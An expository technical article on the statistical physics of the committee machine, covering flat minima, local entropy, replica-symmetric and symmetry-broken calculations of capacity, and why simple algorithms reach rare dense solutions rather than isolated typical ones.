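# Flat minima and generalisation in the committee machine

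## The committee machine and what flatness means in it

A committee machine is a neural network with a single layer of hidden units, whose output is the majority vote of those units. Like any neural network, it has adjustable numbers called weights, and training changes them until the network gives the right answers on a set of examples. Physicists began studying it in the early 1990s. It is about the simplest network with more than one layer, and methods first developed for disordered magnets can predict its behaviour when it is very large.

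The committee machine is of interest today because of a puzzle about bigger networks. A modern network usually has far more weights than it needs to fit its training examples, so an enormous number of weight settings fit them perfectly. Some of these settings predict well on new examples and others badly. One old proposal is that the good ones lie in flat regions, where small changes to the weights don't worsen the fit. Nobody can survey all the perfect fits of a network with millions of weights, but a calculation comes close for the committee machine. Baldassi, Pittorino and Zecchina (2019), in *Shaping the learning landscape in neural networks around wide flat minima*, found that the overwhelming majority of the committee machine's perfect fits lie in narrow minima. A rare minority lie in wide flat regions, yet simple learning algorithms reach them.

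### The network

The classical version has N inputs, K hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and passes on only the sign of the sum, +1 or −1. The output unit adds the K signs and takes the sign again:

τₖ = sign(wₖ · xₖ)  and  σ = sign(Σₖ τₖ)

Here wₖ stands for the weights of unit k and xₖ for its inputs. The weights from the hidden units to the output are all fixed at 1, so training changes only the first layer. K is normally odd, which rules out a tie, as *Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks* explains.

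In a tree committee machine, the N inputs are split into K separate blocks of N/K, and each block feeds one hidden unit, for N weights in all. In a fully connected machine, every input feeds every hidden unit, for NK weights. The tree is easier to analyse because with random inputs the sums in different units are independent. In their review *Neural networks*, Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023) note that the first analyses dealt with the tree and that the fully connected case followed soon after.

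A small vote can be done by hand. Take a tree with six inputs, two per unit.

- Unit 1 has weights (2, −1) and receives (+1, +1). Its sum is 1, so its output is +1.
- Unit 2 has weights (1, 1) and receives (−1, −1). Its sum is −2, so its output is −1.
- Unit 3 has weights (−1, 3) and receives (+1, +1). Its sum is 2, so its output is +1.

The units vote two to one for +1. If the correct answer is +1, the network is right even though unit 2 is wrong. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* points out that training corrects the majority vote rather than each unit's output.

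The problem is hard because the weight settings that fit every example perfectly need not form a convex set, so a point halfway between two of them may not be a perfect fit. Suppose an example has answer +1, and the three hidden units have sums +1, +1 and −2 under one setting of the weights and −2, +1 and +1 under another. Both settings give the right answer by majority vote. Averaging the weights gives sums of −0.5, +1 and −0.5, so the network answers −1. A single sign unit cannot fail this way, because the average of two positive sums is positive.

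Later work also uses the name for networks with smooth hidden units and fixed second-layer weights that are not all equal to 1. For example, *A Flatness-Generalization Relation in the Teacher-Student Tree-Committee Machine* (Annesi, Straziota and Malatesta, 2026) uses smooth units and fixed second-layer weights that sum to zero.

### Learning problems, load and capacity

A training example, or pattern, consists of N inputs and their correct answer, the label. The error-counting loss is the number of training patterns the network gets wrong. A solution is a setting of the weights for which this loss is zero.

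How hard it is to find a solution depends on the load α, the number of training patterns divided by the number of trainable weights. Papers define α differently, which can mislead readers. For the fully connected machine, *The committee machine* (2018) defines α as the number of samples per input, which is K times larger than the load defined above. In *Entropic gradient descent algorithms and wide flat minima*, Pittorino, Lucibello and colleagues (2020) trained a fully connected machine with 784 inputs and 9 hidden units on 500 patterns. That is 0.64 patterns per input, but the machine has 7,056 weights, so the load is only 0.07.

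Theorists study two kinds of learning problem. In the storage problem, the patterns and their labels are both random, and the two possible labels are equally likely. Every network therefore gets half of all new patterns wrong, which leaves only the questions of whether solutions exist and how they are arranged. As the load rises, solutions become scarcer, and above a critical load, the capacity αc, a large network almost surely has none. For a single sign unit, Gabrié and colleagues give a capacity of 2 when the weights can take any value and about 0.83 when each weight must be +1 or −1.

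In the teacher-student problem, one network, the teacher, labels the patterns, and a second network, the student, learns only from those labelled patterns. Because the labels follow a rule, the test error is well defined. In classification, it is the probability that the student and teacher disagree on a new input. The teacher is often a network of the same design as the student, which guarantees that a perfect student exists.

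Physicists measure how close two networks are by their overlap, the normalised dot product of their weight vectors. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Two single sign units with overlap 0.9 have weight vectors about 26° apart, so they give different answers on 26/180 of random inputs, or roughly 14%. If the weights are scaled so that their average square is 1, the squared distance between two settings is 2(1 − overlap) per weight. For weights of ±1, the fraction of weights that differ is (1 − overlap)/2.

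### Typical and atypical solutions

Below capacity, a large network has exponentially many solutions, and the natural way to count them is by their entropy, the logarithm of their number divided by the number of weights. This measure can miss flat minima. Suppose, for illustration, that a network with N weights has e^(0.3N) solutions in narrow minima and e^(0.1N) in flat ones. With N = 1,000, there are about 10^43 flat solutions, but the narrow ones outnumber them by a factor of e^200, or about 10^87. Anyone who drew solutions uniformly at random would almost certainly never find a flat one.

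Calculating the total has the same problem. When N is 1,000, the logarithm of e^(0.3N) + e^(0.1N), divided by N, agrees with 0.3 to more than eighty decimal places, so the flat solutions have no noticeable effect on the result.

A typical solution is one that a uniform random draw almost surely produces, and atypical solutions are exponentially rarer. The standard tool for studying typical solutions is the replica calculation, a non-rigorous method for averaging a logarithm over random training data. When the solutions split into separate clusters, the calculation takes a more elaborate form called replica symmetry breaking. Finding atypical solutions requires a calculation that gives extra weight to solutions with many neighbours.

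The distinction matters because learning algorithms do not sample solutions uniformly. For a single unit with ±1 weights, Gabrié and colleagues report that typical solutions are isolated, with no other solution close by, while the solutions that efficient algorithms find have a high density of others around them. A theory of typical solutions can therefore be correct without describing the networks that training produces.

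### Where the idea of flat minima came from

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight settings over which the error stays approximately constant. They argued for seeking flat minima because the weights there can be described in fewer bits, and the minimum description length principle holds that models with shorter descriptions overfit less. A weight can be described by repeatedly halving an interval, at one bit per halving, until the interval lies inside the range of values that work equally well. If that range is a thousand times narrower, the description needs about ten more bits.

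They also built an algorithm that searches for such regions. One of their tests was a tiny task with two inputs and 200 training points, where noisy labels meant no method could get below 9.27% errors. Ten networks trained in the ordinary way ended 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above that limit. Ten trained with the flat-minimum search, from the same starting weights, ended at most 0.25 points above it.

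Interest revived when Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, looked at why networks predict worse when each training step uses a large batch of examples. They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training set. The larger batches gave lower test accuracy on all six, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points, and solutions that were mostly ten to a hundred times sharper. The paper measures sharpness as the greatest rise in the loss within a small box around the solution. The experiment shows that sharpness and poor prediction occurred together, but not that one causes the other, since batch size could affect both.

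### Four measures of flatness

Researchers have given "flat" several precise definitions, which do not always agree. Four of them matter for the committee machine.

Local entropy counts the solutions in the neighbourhood of a given one. For weights of ±1, fix a reference solution w and a distance D, the fraction of weights that may differ from it. Then

S(D, w) = (1/N) ln [number of solutions that differ from w in exactly DN weights]

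An isolated solution has no other solutions within a small distance D, whereas a solution in a dense region has exponentially many. For continuous weights, the volume of nearby solutions replaces their number.

Raw local entropy is hard to interpret because there are more weight settings at larger distances, whether or not they are solutions. With ±1 weights and D = 0.02, it cannot exceed 0.098 even when there are no patterns to satisfy. Normalised local entropy subtracts this maximum, leaving the logarithm, per weight, of the *fraction* of nearby settings that are solutions, so it is never above 0. For trained networks, Pittorino and colleagues use a version that measures the fraction of all settings within a given distance whose training error is no higher than the reference's.

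Normalised local entropy is a logarithm per weight, so even a value close to 0 can mean that few of the nearby settings are solutions. In a network with 1,000 weights, a value of −0.001 means that 37% of them are solutions, while −0.01 means that only e^(−10), or one in 22,000, are. With continuous weights, the value approaches 0 at very short distances around almost every solution. In a wide flat minimum, it stays near 0 out to a distance that does not shrink to 0 as the network grows, or equivalently down to an overlap that does not approach 1.

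Local energy is the average increase in training error when the weights are disturbed at random. It can be estimated by sampling, even for a large network. Pittorino and colleagues multiply each weight by 1 + σz, where z is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution and σ sets the strength of the disturbance, and they record how local energy changes as σ increases. Local entropy is much harder to estimate because it is a volume in a space with as many dimensions as there are weights, though the belief propagation algorithm can estimate it for committee machines.

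Local entropy and local energy can rank two solutions in opposite orders. Suppose that around solution A, half of the nearby weight settings make no errors and the other half get 10% of the training patterns wrong, while around solution B every nearby setting gets 1% wrong. The average error is 5% near A and 1% near B, so B is flatter by local energy. But half of A's neighbours are solutions and none of B's are, so A is flatter by local entropy. Pittorino and colleagues compare local entropy to the size of the lowest valleys and local energy to the average height of the land. They expect the two to agree unless the landscape is unusually rough, but the definitions don't guarantee this, so it should be checked.

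The last measure is the spectrum of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along different directions in weight space. The largest is the curvature in the sharpest direction, and it can be far above the mean. If 5 eigenvalues out of 100 equal 20 and the rest are zero, the largest is 20 and the mean is 1. Keskar and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks, where the loss around their sharp solutions rose steeply only within a small subspace, about 5% of the whole, and was relatively flat in most other directions. Annesi and colleagues also follow the smallest eigenvalue of the main body of the spectrum, which gives the curvature in the softest direction.

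In a committee machine with sign units, the error count moves in whole steps, so its derivatives are zero almost everywhere and its Hessian carries no information. Baldassi and colleagues therefore replaced the sign with the smooth function tanh(βx), which approaches the sign as β grows, and took the Hessian of a mean squared error. They chose the smallest β at which every solution under comparison still made no training errors. Because the second derivative of tanh(βx) scales with β², Hessians computed at different values of β are not comparable.

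### An illustration with three units

This toy example, which does not come from any of the works cited, uses a tree machine with three hidden units, two weights per unit and a single training pattern with label +1. For this pattern, a unit's output depends only on the direction of its weight vector, which is a point on a circle. Half of the circle gives the output +1 and the other half gives −1.

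Turning each weight vector through its own random angle, drawn uniformly between −20° and 20°, gives a neighbour of the network. If all three vectors lie at least 20° inside the correct half-circle, no turn can carry any of them out of it. The fraction of neighbours that are solutions is then 1, so the normalised local entropy is 0.

Suppose instead that each vector lies only 4° inside. A unit goes wrong when its vector turns more than 4° towards the nearer edge, which covers 16 of the 40 available degrees. Each unit therefore stays right with probability 0.6. The majority is right if all three units are, or exactly two:

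0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

The logarithm of 0.648 is −0.434, and dividing by six weights gives −0.072. Smaller turns give smaller losses, and the full curve is what separates a flat solution from a sharp one:

| Largest turn | Each unit right | Majority right | Log of fraction, per weight | Average training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4° | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5° | 0.90 | 0.972 | −0.005 | 0.028 |
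| 10° | 0.70 | 0.784 | −0.041 | 0.216 |
| 20° | 0.60 | 0.648 | −0.072 | 0.352 |

Up to 4°, this solution is indistinguishable from the safe one. With a single pattern, the average error is one minus the fraction of solutions, so local energy and local entropy give the same information. They can give different information only when there are several patterns.

The vote also affects flatness. Suppose two units lie 4° inside the correct half and the third lies more than 20° inside the wrong half. The network is right by two votes to one, but only if both correct units stay correct. For turns of up to 20°, they both do so with probability 0.36, and the value per weight falls to −0.170. If those two units lie 20° inside the correct half instead, such turns never make the network fail, however wrong the third unit is.

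### Rescaling, and flatness without symmetries

The most serious objection to this idea is that flatness may depend on how a network is parametrised rather than on the function it computes. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) makes this argument for networks of rectified linear units (ReLU), which pass on a positive sum unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Doubling all the weights going into such a unit doubles its output, and halving the weights coming out of it cancels the effect. The network still computes the same function, so its test error is unchanged, but it is now at a different point in weight space.

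A network with one ReLU unit shows how rescaling changes curvature. Suppose the unit has incoming weight w and outgoing weight v, and the network is trained to output 1 when the input is 1, with loss ½(vw − 1)². At w = v = 1 the fit is perfect and the eigenvalues of the Hessian are 2 and 0. At w = 10 and v = 0.1 the network computes the same function, so the fit is still perfect, but the eigenvalues are 100.01 and 0. Dinh and colleagues proved that for any minimum with a nonzero Hessian in a one-hidden-layer ReLU network, rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large.

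Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition fails in the opposite way. Around a minimum there is a small region where the loss barely changes. Rescaling maps this region to others where the loss is just as low, and repeated rescaling links infinitely many separate regions of the same volume. Every minimum therefore has infinite flat volume, so the measure is the same for all of them.

According to *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), flatness measures corrected for one kind of rescaling can still change under other kinds, such as neuron-by-neuron rescaling.

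The committee machine avoids most of this. The output of a sign unit does not depend on the length of its weight vector, and the second-layer weights are fixed at 1, so the incoming weights cannot be rescaled against them. But a longer weight vector still looks flatter while computing the same function. A vector of length 1 that lies 4° inside the correct half-circle is 0.07 from the edge, and a vector of length 10 in the same direction is 0.7 from it. Baldassi and colleagues remove this ambiguity by giving every unit's weight vector the same fixed length. When they replace the sign by tanh(βx), the scale matters again, but β then has the same effect as the length, and they control it explicitly. Weights of ±1 have no adjustable length.

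Fully connected machines have one more symmetry. Swapping two hidden units, with all their weights, leaves the function unchanged, so a machine with 9 units has up to 9! = 362,880 copies of every solution. The copies are all equally flat, but they make distances misleading, since two networks that compute the same function can appear far apart. To handle both symmetries in deeper networks, Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Networks on Toroids*, rescaled every hidden unit's weights to length 1, compensated in the next layer, and matched up the units of two networks by similarity before measuring the distance between the networks. A tree machine does not need the matching step, because each unit has its own inputs. The smooth tree machine that Annesi and colleagues study has no rescaling symmetry either, and they conclude that Dinh and colleagues' objection does not apply to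 their flatness measures.

*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, September 2026) proposes a definition of flatness that includes the correction. It treats all weight settings connected by a symmetry as a single point and defines flatness as the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues) on the resulting space. In the one-unit example above, this leaves only the product p = vw. The loss becomes ½(p − 1)², and its curvature at the minimum is 1 however the network divides p between v and w.

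Miyagawa proves that a small trace, which is flatness in this sense, limits how strongly the output responds to small input changes near the training data. Given further assumptions about how well the training examples cover the data, this yields a bound on the test error. A second theorem says that if training with random batches of size B and step size η is stable at a solution, the trace there is at most 2B/η. In a small ReLU network with 10 hidden units and 25 training samples, the trace stayed within this limit for all 11 stable combinations of batch size and step size. This confirms the limit but does not test whether the new measure predicts test error better than the old ones.

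The construction also leaves open how to measure distance on the reduced space, and the curvature depends on that choice. If the one-unit network is trained to output 3 instead of 1, the curvature at the minimum is 1 when distance is the change in p, but 9 when it is the change in the logarithm of p. Rescaling the weights changes neither value. The choice is easier for a tree committee machine with sign units, because fixing the length of every weight vector removes all symmetry of this kind, and the angle between two weight vectors is then an obvious measure of distance.

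## Typical solutions in the standard replica calculation

The solutions of a committee machine depend on its training patterns, which are random in the storage problem. Elisabeth Gardner showed in 1988 how to describe the solutions for a typical set of patterns, starting with a single sign unit. The central quantity is the volume V, the fraction of all allowed weight settings that are solutions. V is exponentially small in a large network.

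### Why the logarithm

Averaging V itself over training sets is easy but misleading. Any fixed weight setting gets a random label right with probability ½, so it fits P patterns with probability 2^(−P), and the average of V is therefore 2^(−P). A single sign unit with more than 2N patterns is above capacity and has V = 0 for almost every training set, but the average is still 2^(−P). *Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks* points out that this average must come from a few training sets with exceptionally large volumes.

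Suppose the volume V is 10^(−20) for 999 training sets in 1,000 and 10^(−10) for the last. The average of V is about 10^(−13), ten million times the value for nearly all of them. The average of log₁₀ V is −19.99, very close to the typical value of −20. The average logarithm is more representative because each new pattern removes some fraction of the remaining volume, so V is a product of many factors and ln V is a sum whose fluctuations largely cancel. Physicists therefore calculate φ, the average of ln V divided by N, and take e^(Nφ) as the typical volume.

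### From copies to overlaps

Nobody knows how to average the logarithm directly. The replica method gets round this with an identity:

ln V = lim (Vⁿ − 1)/n as n → 0

For V = 0.01 the logarithm is −4.605, and the right-hand side gives −4.501 at n = 0.01 and −4.595 at n = 0.001. The identity helps because, when n is a whole number, Vⁿ is the probability that n independently drawn weight settings all solve the same training set. These n copies of the network are the replicas.

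The case n = 2 shows how the calculation runs. Take two weight vectors of a single sign unit with overlap q, so that the angle between them is θ = arccos q. Both get a random pattern right with probability ½(1 − θ/π), which is 0.25 at q = 0 and 0.43 at q = 0.9. Similar networks thus fit the same patterns more often. But similar pairs are also rarer, since the share of pairs with overlap near q falls as (1 − q²)^(N/2). The average volume of solution pairs at overlap q is the product of the two effects, e^(N·S(q)), with

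S(q) = ½ ln(1 − q²) + α ln[½(1 − θ/π)]

At load 1 the two terms compete as follows:

| Overlap q | Scarcity of such pairs | Chance that both fit | S(q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| 0.44 | −0.11 | −1.13 | −1.24 |
| 0.9 | −0.83 | −0.85 | −1.68 |

S peaks near q = 0.44. With N = 1,000 weights, pairs near that overlap outweigh unrelated pairs by a factor of about e^147, so the peak alone determines the average. Keeping only the peak is called the saddle-point method, and it becomes exact as N grows.

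With n replicas there are n(n − 1)/2 overlaps, arranged in a matrix Q with ones on its diagonal. The function to maximise is

S(Q) = ½ ln det Q + α ln[probability that n settings with overlaps Q all get a random pattern right]

The number of overlaps does not grow with N, so a problem with thousands of weights reduces to one with a few unknowns. In a tree committee machine, each pair of replicas has one overlap per hidden unit, but the units are interchangeable and the calculation gives all these overlaps the same value.

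The last step takes n to zero. Averaging Vⁿ counts each training set in proportion to Vⁿ, so at n = 1 and n = 2 the exceptional sets with large volumes get more weight. As n shrinks, the weights become more equal and the typical sets dominate.

Two steps in the replica calculation lack a proof. The formula is derived for whole values of n but has to hold for n near 0, and the calculation takes N to infinity before n goes to 0, although the definition requires the opposite order. In *Statistical Physics Methods for Non-Convex Neural Network Models*, Annesi (2025) gives the exchange of limits as the main reason the method is considered heuristic. For a single sign unit, an exact counting argument independently gives the same capacity of 2.

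### One overlap or several

To take n to zero, one has to assume a form for Q. The simplest choice, replica symmetry, gives every pair of replicas the same overlap q. For a single sign unit the result is

φ = min over q of { ½[q/(1 − q) + ln(1 − q)] + α ⟨ln H(−z√(q/(1 − q)))⟩ }

where z is a standard normal variable, the angle brackets average over it, and H(x) is the probability that another such variable exceeds x. (Below n = 1 the maximum over q turns into a minimum.) For a new pattern, the sums that different solutions produce scatter around a common value √q·z with spread √(1 − q). H is then the fraction of solutions that also get the new pattern right. As the load rises towards 2, q rises towards 1 and the solutions shrink to a point.

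The minimising q is the overlap between two solutions drawn at random. If q has a single value, practically every pair of solutions is equally far apart, as happens when they all lie in one connected region.

Replica symmetry breaking allows the overlap to take several values. The scheme used here, which Giorgio Parisi devised for disordered magnets, starts by sorting the replicas into groups of size m, with overlap q₁ inside a group and a smaller overlap q₀ between groups. As n goes to zero, m becomes a number between 0 and 1, and two random solutions have overlap q₀ with probability m and q₁ with probability 1 − m. The solutions lie in separate clusters, and if m = 0.6, two random solutions share a cluster 40% of the time.

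Each further step of replica symmetry breaking adds another level of clusters within clusters. In the limit of infinitely many steps, called full replica symmetry breaking, a continuous function q(x) replaces the list of overlaps. Here x is the fraction of solution pairs whose overlap is below q(x).

### Why hidden units split the solutions

The solutions of a single sign unit with continuous weights form a convex set. Monasson and Zecchina, in *Weight Space Structure and Internal Representations*, explained how hidden units change this set. They used internal representations, which list the outputs of the hidden units for the training patterns. With three hidden units and label +1, four of the eight possible lists for one pattern give the correct majority. There are therefore 4^P acceptable internal representations for P patterns, or 2^((K−1)P) with K hidden units. Fixing one of them prescribes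 the output of each hidden unit for every pattern, as for a single sign unit, so the weights that produce it form a convex cell, which may be empty. The set of solutions is the union of these cells.

Two cells touch if one hidden unit can change its output on one pattern without changing the machine's output. In a parity machine, whose output is the product of its hidden outputs, changing any one hidden output reverses the result, so no two cells touch. In a committee machine with three hidden units, a unanimous vote can become two to one, but if the vote is already two to one, neither unit in the majority can change its output without reversing the result.

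Two patterns are enough to split the solutions of a tree with three units into two separate regions. Suppose both patterns have label +1, and pattern B gives units 1 and 2 the negatives of their inputs from pattern A. Each of these units then gets one pattern right and the other wrong. For the majority to be right on both patterns, unit 3 must get both right, and units 1 and 2 must get different patterns right. Either unit 1 is right on A and unit 2 on B, or the other way round. Moving between these two arrangements would require both units to switch at the same instant, because if one switches first, both are wrong on the same pattern.

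If pattern B's inputs are nearly, but not exactly, the reverse of A's, unit 1 gets both patterns right in a narrow range of directions, and unit 2 can switch while unit 1 stays in that range. Adding more patterns can make such a switch impossible.

At low load there are enormously many cells. Each hidden unit of a tree sees N/K inputs and can almost surely realise any labelling of up to twice that many patterns, so every acceptable internal representation occurs as long as α is below 2/K. With 300 inputs, three units and 150 patterns, that is about 10^90 cells. Replica symmetry still holds here, because two random solutions almost never share a cell and their overlap always takes the same value. The replica-symmetric calculation, which uses this single overlap, therefore gives the right total volume but does not show that the solution set is made of many cells.

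At a higher load the symmetry breaks. In Monasson and Zecchina's picture, there are then a finite number of large regions, each containing exponentially many cells. They tested this picture numerically on the parity machine with three units, where the calculation is much easier than for the committee machine.

### Where the solutions cluster and where they vanish

In 1992, Barkai, Hansel and Sompolinsky, in *Broken symmetries in multilayered perceptrons*, and Engel and colleagues applied the replica method to the tree committee machine. Under replica symmetry, the calculated capacity grows as √K, where K is the number of hidden units, but Mitchison and Durbin had proved in 1989 that the capacity cannot grow faster than ln K. Barkai and colleagues found that the symmetry breaks far below capacity, at a load that stays finite as K grows. Simulations with three hidden units confirmed this.

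For K = 3, Baldassi and colleagues report that the solutions form clusters above a load of 1.76 and that the capacity is 3.02. A tree with 3,000 weights would thus have clustered solutions above about 5,280 patterns and no solutions above about 9,060. For large K the clusters appear at a load of about 2.95, and the capacity grows as √(ln K). Barkai and colleagues found that the clusters' entropies differ by a relative amount of order 1/N, so one cluster may be several times larger than another but not exponentially larger.

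The √(ln K) law comes from counting cells. Monasson and Zecchina (1995), in *Learning and Generalization Theories of Large Committee–Machines*, calculated that the number of cells that make up most of the volume is e^(N·s), where for large K and α

s ≈ ln K − π²α²/256

This reaches zero at α = (16/π)√(ln K), or about 5.1√(ln K). The count of all non-empty cells vanishes at the same load, so they expect it to be the capacity. The predicted capacity is 10.9 for 101 hidden units and 15.5 for 10,001, so a network with about a hundred times as many units stores less than 1.5 times as many patterns per weight. The derivation is not a proof, and it assumes replica symmetry in the count of cells, which is slightly unstable for any finite K, though the instability shrinks as 1/K.

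The formula also fails for small machines. At K = 3 it gives 5.3, far above the capacity of 3.02. In a direct count, the dominant cells disappear at 2.9 and the last cells at 3.5. No cells should exist above the capacity, so the replica-symmetric count is unreliable there.

*Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks* reports that in a fully connected machine the factor 16/π becomes 16/(π − 2), which is 2.75 times larger. The hidden units' weight vectors are negatively correlated at capacity, which lets the machine store more patterns. If they were orthogonal, a single sign unit with the sum of their weights would agree with the committee on about 80% of random inputs, and a single unit has limited capacity.

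### Full symmetry breaking in very wide machines

One step of replica symmetry breaking is still an approximation. Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi (2024), in *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks*, did the calculation with full replica symmetry breaking for tree machines with infinitely many hidden units and smooth or ReLU activations.

In the limit of many hidden units, the sum of their outputs is Gaussian. The formulas for a single unit then apply, except that the overlap between two networks' hidden outputs replaces q in the term for fitting the patterns. For sign units this overlap is (2/π) arcsin q, which is only 0.91 when q = 0.99. Two networks with almost the same weights therefore still differ in many hidden outputs, so the capacity of a sign-unit machine grows without limit as units are added. With smooth units or ReLUs, the hidden outputs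 converge as fast as the weights do, and the capacity stays finite at infinite width.

Annesi and colleagues solved the equations numerically with 100 steps of symmetry breaking. They tracked how fast ln V falls when every pattern must be correct by a small extra margin. This rate diverges at capacity, and its inverse falls linearly to zero, so extending the line to zero gives the capacity. The linear behaviour is well supported but unproven.

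| Hidden units | Symmetry breaks at | Capacity, replica-symmetric | Capacity, one step | Capacity, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.721 | 2.934 | 2.664 | 2.650 |
| tanh | 1.753 | 2.356 | 2.306 | 2.305 |
| erf | 1.720 | 2.451 | 2.375 | 2.373 |
| Swish | 1.806 | 2.424 | 2.386 | 2.384 |

Replica symmetry overestimates the capacity by 2% to 11%, while one step of replica symmetry breaking is off by about 0.5% for ReLU and less than 0.1% for the others. The capacity of 3.02 for three sign units comes from a one-step calculation. The table suggests that the error in this value is small, though the table covers different units and infinite width.

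Annesi and colleagues also trained ReLU tree machines with 100 hidden units and up to 4,000 weights by gradient descent. Gradient descent stopped finding solutions at a load clearly below 2.650, and its success rate dropped more sharply in larger networks. They conclude that gradient descent tends towards highly atypical solutions and fails when those become inaccessible. Whether better algorithms could find solutions up to 2.650 is an open question.

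### Isolated solutions with binary weights

When every weight must be +1 or −1, V becomes a count of solutions. The average number of solutions is 2^N × 2^(−P), so the capacity of a committee machine cannot exceed 1 for any K. Barkai and colleagues calculated a capacity of 0.92 for a tree with three units and 0.95 for many units, and found no replica symmetry breaking below capacity. An exhaustive search over weight settings in small three-unit networks agreed closely with the value of 0.92.

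Replica symmetry does not imply that the solutions form one connected set. In the single unit with binary weights, typical solutions are isolated at every load above zero, and reaching the nearest other solution requires flipping a finite fraction of the weights. The calculation is still replica-symmetric because there are exponentially many of these isolated solutions and two random ones always have the same overlap.

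A rough count shows why typical solutions are isolated. Flipping a small fraction D of the weights rotates the weight vector by about 2√D, so the share of patterns that might become misclassified is proportional to √D. The probability that a given set of flips keeps every pattern correctly classified therefore falls exponentially in N√D, while the number of ways to choose the flips grows only as e^(N·D·ln(e/D)). When D is small, √D is much larger than D·ln(e/D), so there are probably no other solutions nearby.

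Consider a unit with 100,000 binary weights and 50,000 patterns, and treat the starting solution as a random setting that fits them all. There are about e^788 ways to flip 100 weights. After 100 flips, the probability that a given pattern is still classified correctly is 0.98, and the probability that all 50,000 are is e^(−1017). The expected number of solutions 100 flips away is therefore about e^(−230). Other solutions start to appear only at around 200 flips, and that distance grows in proportion to the number of weights. The same reasoning applies to a tree committee machine, where the flips rotate every hidden unit's weight vector and a single vote decides many patterns. With continuous weights, a solution always has others nearby, because a small enough change never moves a pattern across the decision boundary.

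### Solutions that should be hard to find

On this evidence, training a network with binary weights should be nearly hopeless. Zecchina and Perrupato (2026), in *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions*, compare the landscape to a golf course, with point-like solutions scattered far apart. It also has exponentially many local minima where the network still misclassifies a few patterns. These minima trap Monte Carlo algorithms that obey detailed balance, the rule which ensures that, given enough time, an algorithm visits weight settings with the same number of errors equally often.

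But Baldassi and colleagues recount that simple algorithms dropping this rule solve the problem efficiently and reach atypical solutions in dense regions. The isolated solutions still outnumber the rest at loads where learning is easy. Zecchina and Perrupato report that, in a related model, algorithms aimed at the isolated solutions take time exponential in N.

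## The calculation that finds rare flat solutions

Simple algorithms solve the learning problem even though its typical solutions are isolated, so they must reach solutions that the standard replica calculation misses. The standard calculation counts every solution equally, but a calculation that gives more weight to solutions with many others nearby can find the ones it misses. Physicists first did this for the binary perceptron, a single sign unit with weights of ±1, and later for the committee machine.

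### Weighting solutions by their neighbours

In *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*, Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015) gave numerical evidence that a simple algorithm can find solutions unlike the typical ones. They used the algorithm to solve a storage problem with 1,001 binary weights at a load of 0.4. From its solution they started a random walk that flipped one weight at a time, staying within the set of solutions. These walks could cover distances proportional to the number of weights, while a walk from a typical solution could not take a single step.

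To describe such solutions, they replaced the ordinary count with the weighted sum

Z = Σ n(w, D)^y

over all solutions w, where n(w, D) is the number of solutions that differ from w in a fraction D of the weights. Since n(w, D) = e^(N·S(D, w)), where S is the local entropy, each solution w has weight e^(yN·S). Setting y = 0 gives back the ordinary count, and raising y favours solutions in crowded neighbourhoods.

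Take the earlier illustration of a network with e^(0.3N) ordinary solutions and e^(0.1N) rarer ones in crowded neighbourhoods. Suppose that each ordinary solution has e^(0.02N) others at distance D and each crowded one has e^(0.09N). Their shares of Z are then e^((0.3 + 0.02y)N) and e^((0.1 + 0.09y)N):

| y | Exponent per weight, ordinary | Exponent per weight, crowded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
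| 2 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With 1,000 weights, the crowded solutions already lead by e^10, or about 22,000 to one, at y = 3.

A real network has solutions at every level of crowding, so the group that dominates Z changes gradually as y rises. The group's local entropy goes up and its external entropy goes down. The external entropy is the logarithm of the number of solutions in the group, divided by the number of weights. When it reaches zero, the most crowded solutions dominate.

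Baldassi and colleagues calculated the average of ln Z by the replica method, assuming replica symmetry. At every load and distance, the external entropy was negative beyond some value of y. A negative entropy would mean fewer than one solution, which is impossible, so replica symmetry must fail there. They therefore stopped at the value of y where the external entropy is zero, and they regard the resulting local entropies as probable lower bounds on the true maximum.

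### Dense regions in the binary perceptron

For every load below the capacity of 0.833, the calculation gives a positive local entropy at short distances. This entropy almost equals its value with no patterns to learn, when every setting of the weights is a solution, so almost every setting near the most crowded solutions also solves the problem. The dense region shrinks as the load rises and vanishes at capacity.

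Up to a load of about 0.77, the local entropy rises steadily with distance. Above that load, the calculation gives impossible results over a range of distances, and from about 0.79 it has no solution in part of that range. Baldassi and colleagues speculated that the dense cores belong to one huge connected structure below 0.77, and that this structure breaks into separate pieces above it. The simple algorithms known at the time stopped working at loads between 0.69 and 0.75, just below the suspected break. Zecchina and Perrupato still describe the break, and the idea that it limits efficient algorithms, as conjectures.

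Consistent with this, numerical experiments using belief propagation estimated that the local entropy around a simple algorithm's solution was well above that around a typical solution, but below the theoretical curve for the solutions with the most neighbours. Part of the gap to the theoretical curve arises because the calculation uses, at each distance, whichever reference solution has the most neighbours at that distance, whereas the algorithm's solution stays the same along its whole curve. The theoretical curve is therefore an upper envelope over many reference solutions, and this is also true for the committee machine.

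A follow-up, *Local entropy as a measure for sampling solutions in Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015), allowed the reference to be any setting of the weights, whether or not it solved the problem. The replica-symmetric calculation then gave impossible results, such as a positive local entropy above the capacity, where no solutions exist. One step of replica symmetry breaking, with y taken to infinity, removed this error. The external entropy was still slightly negative, but it went to zero at short distances.

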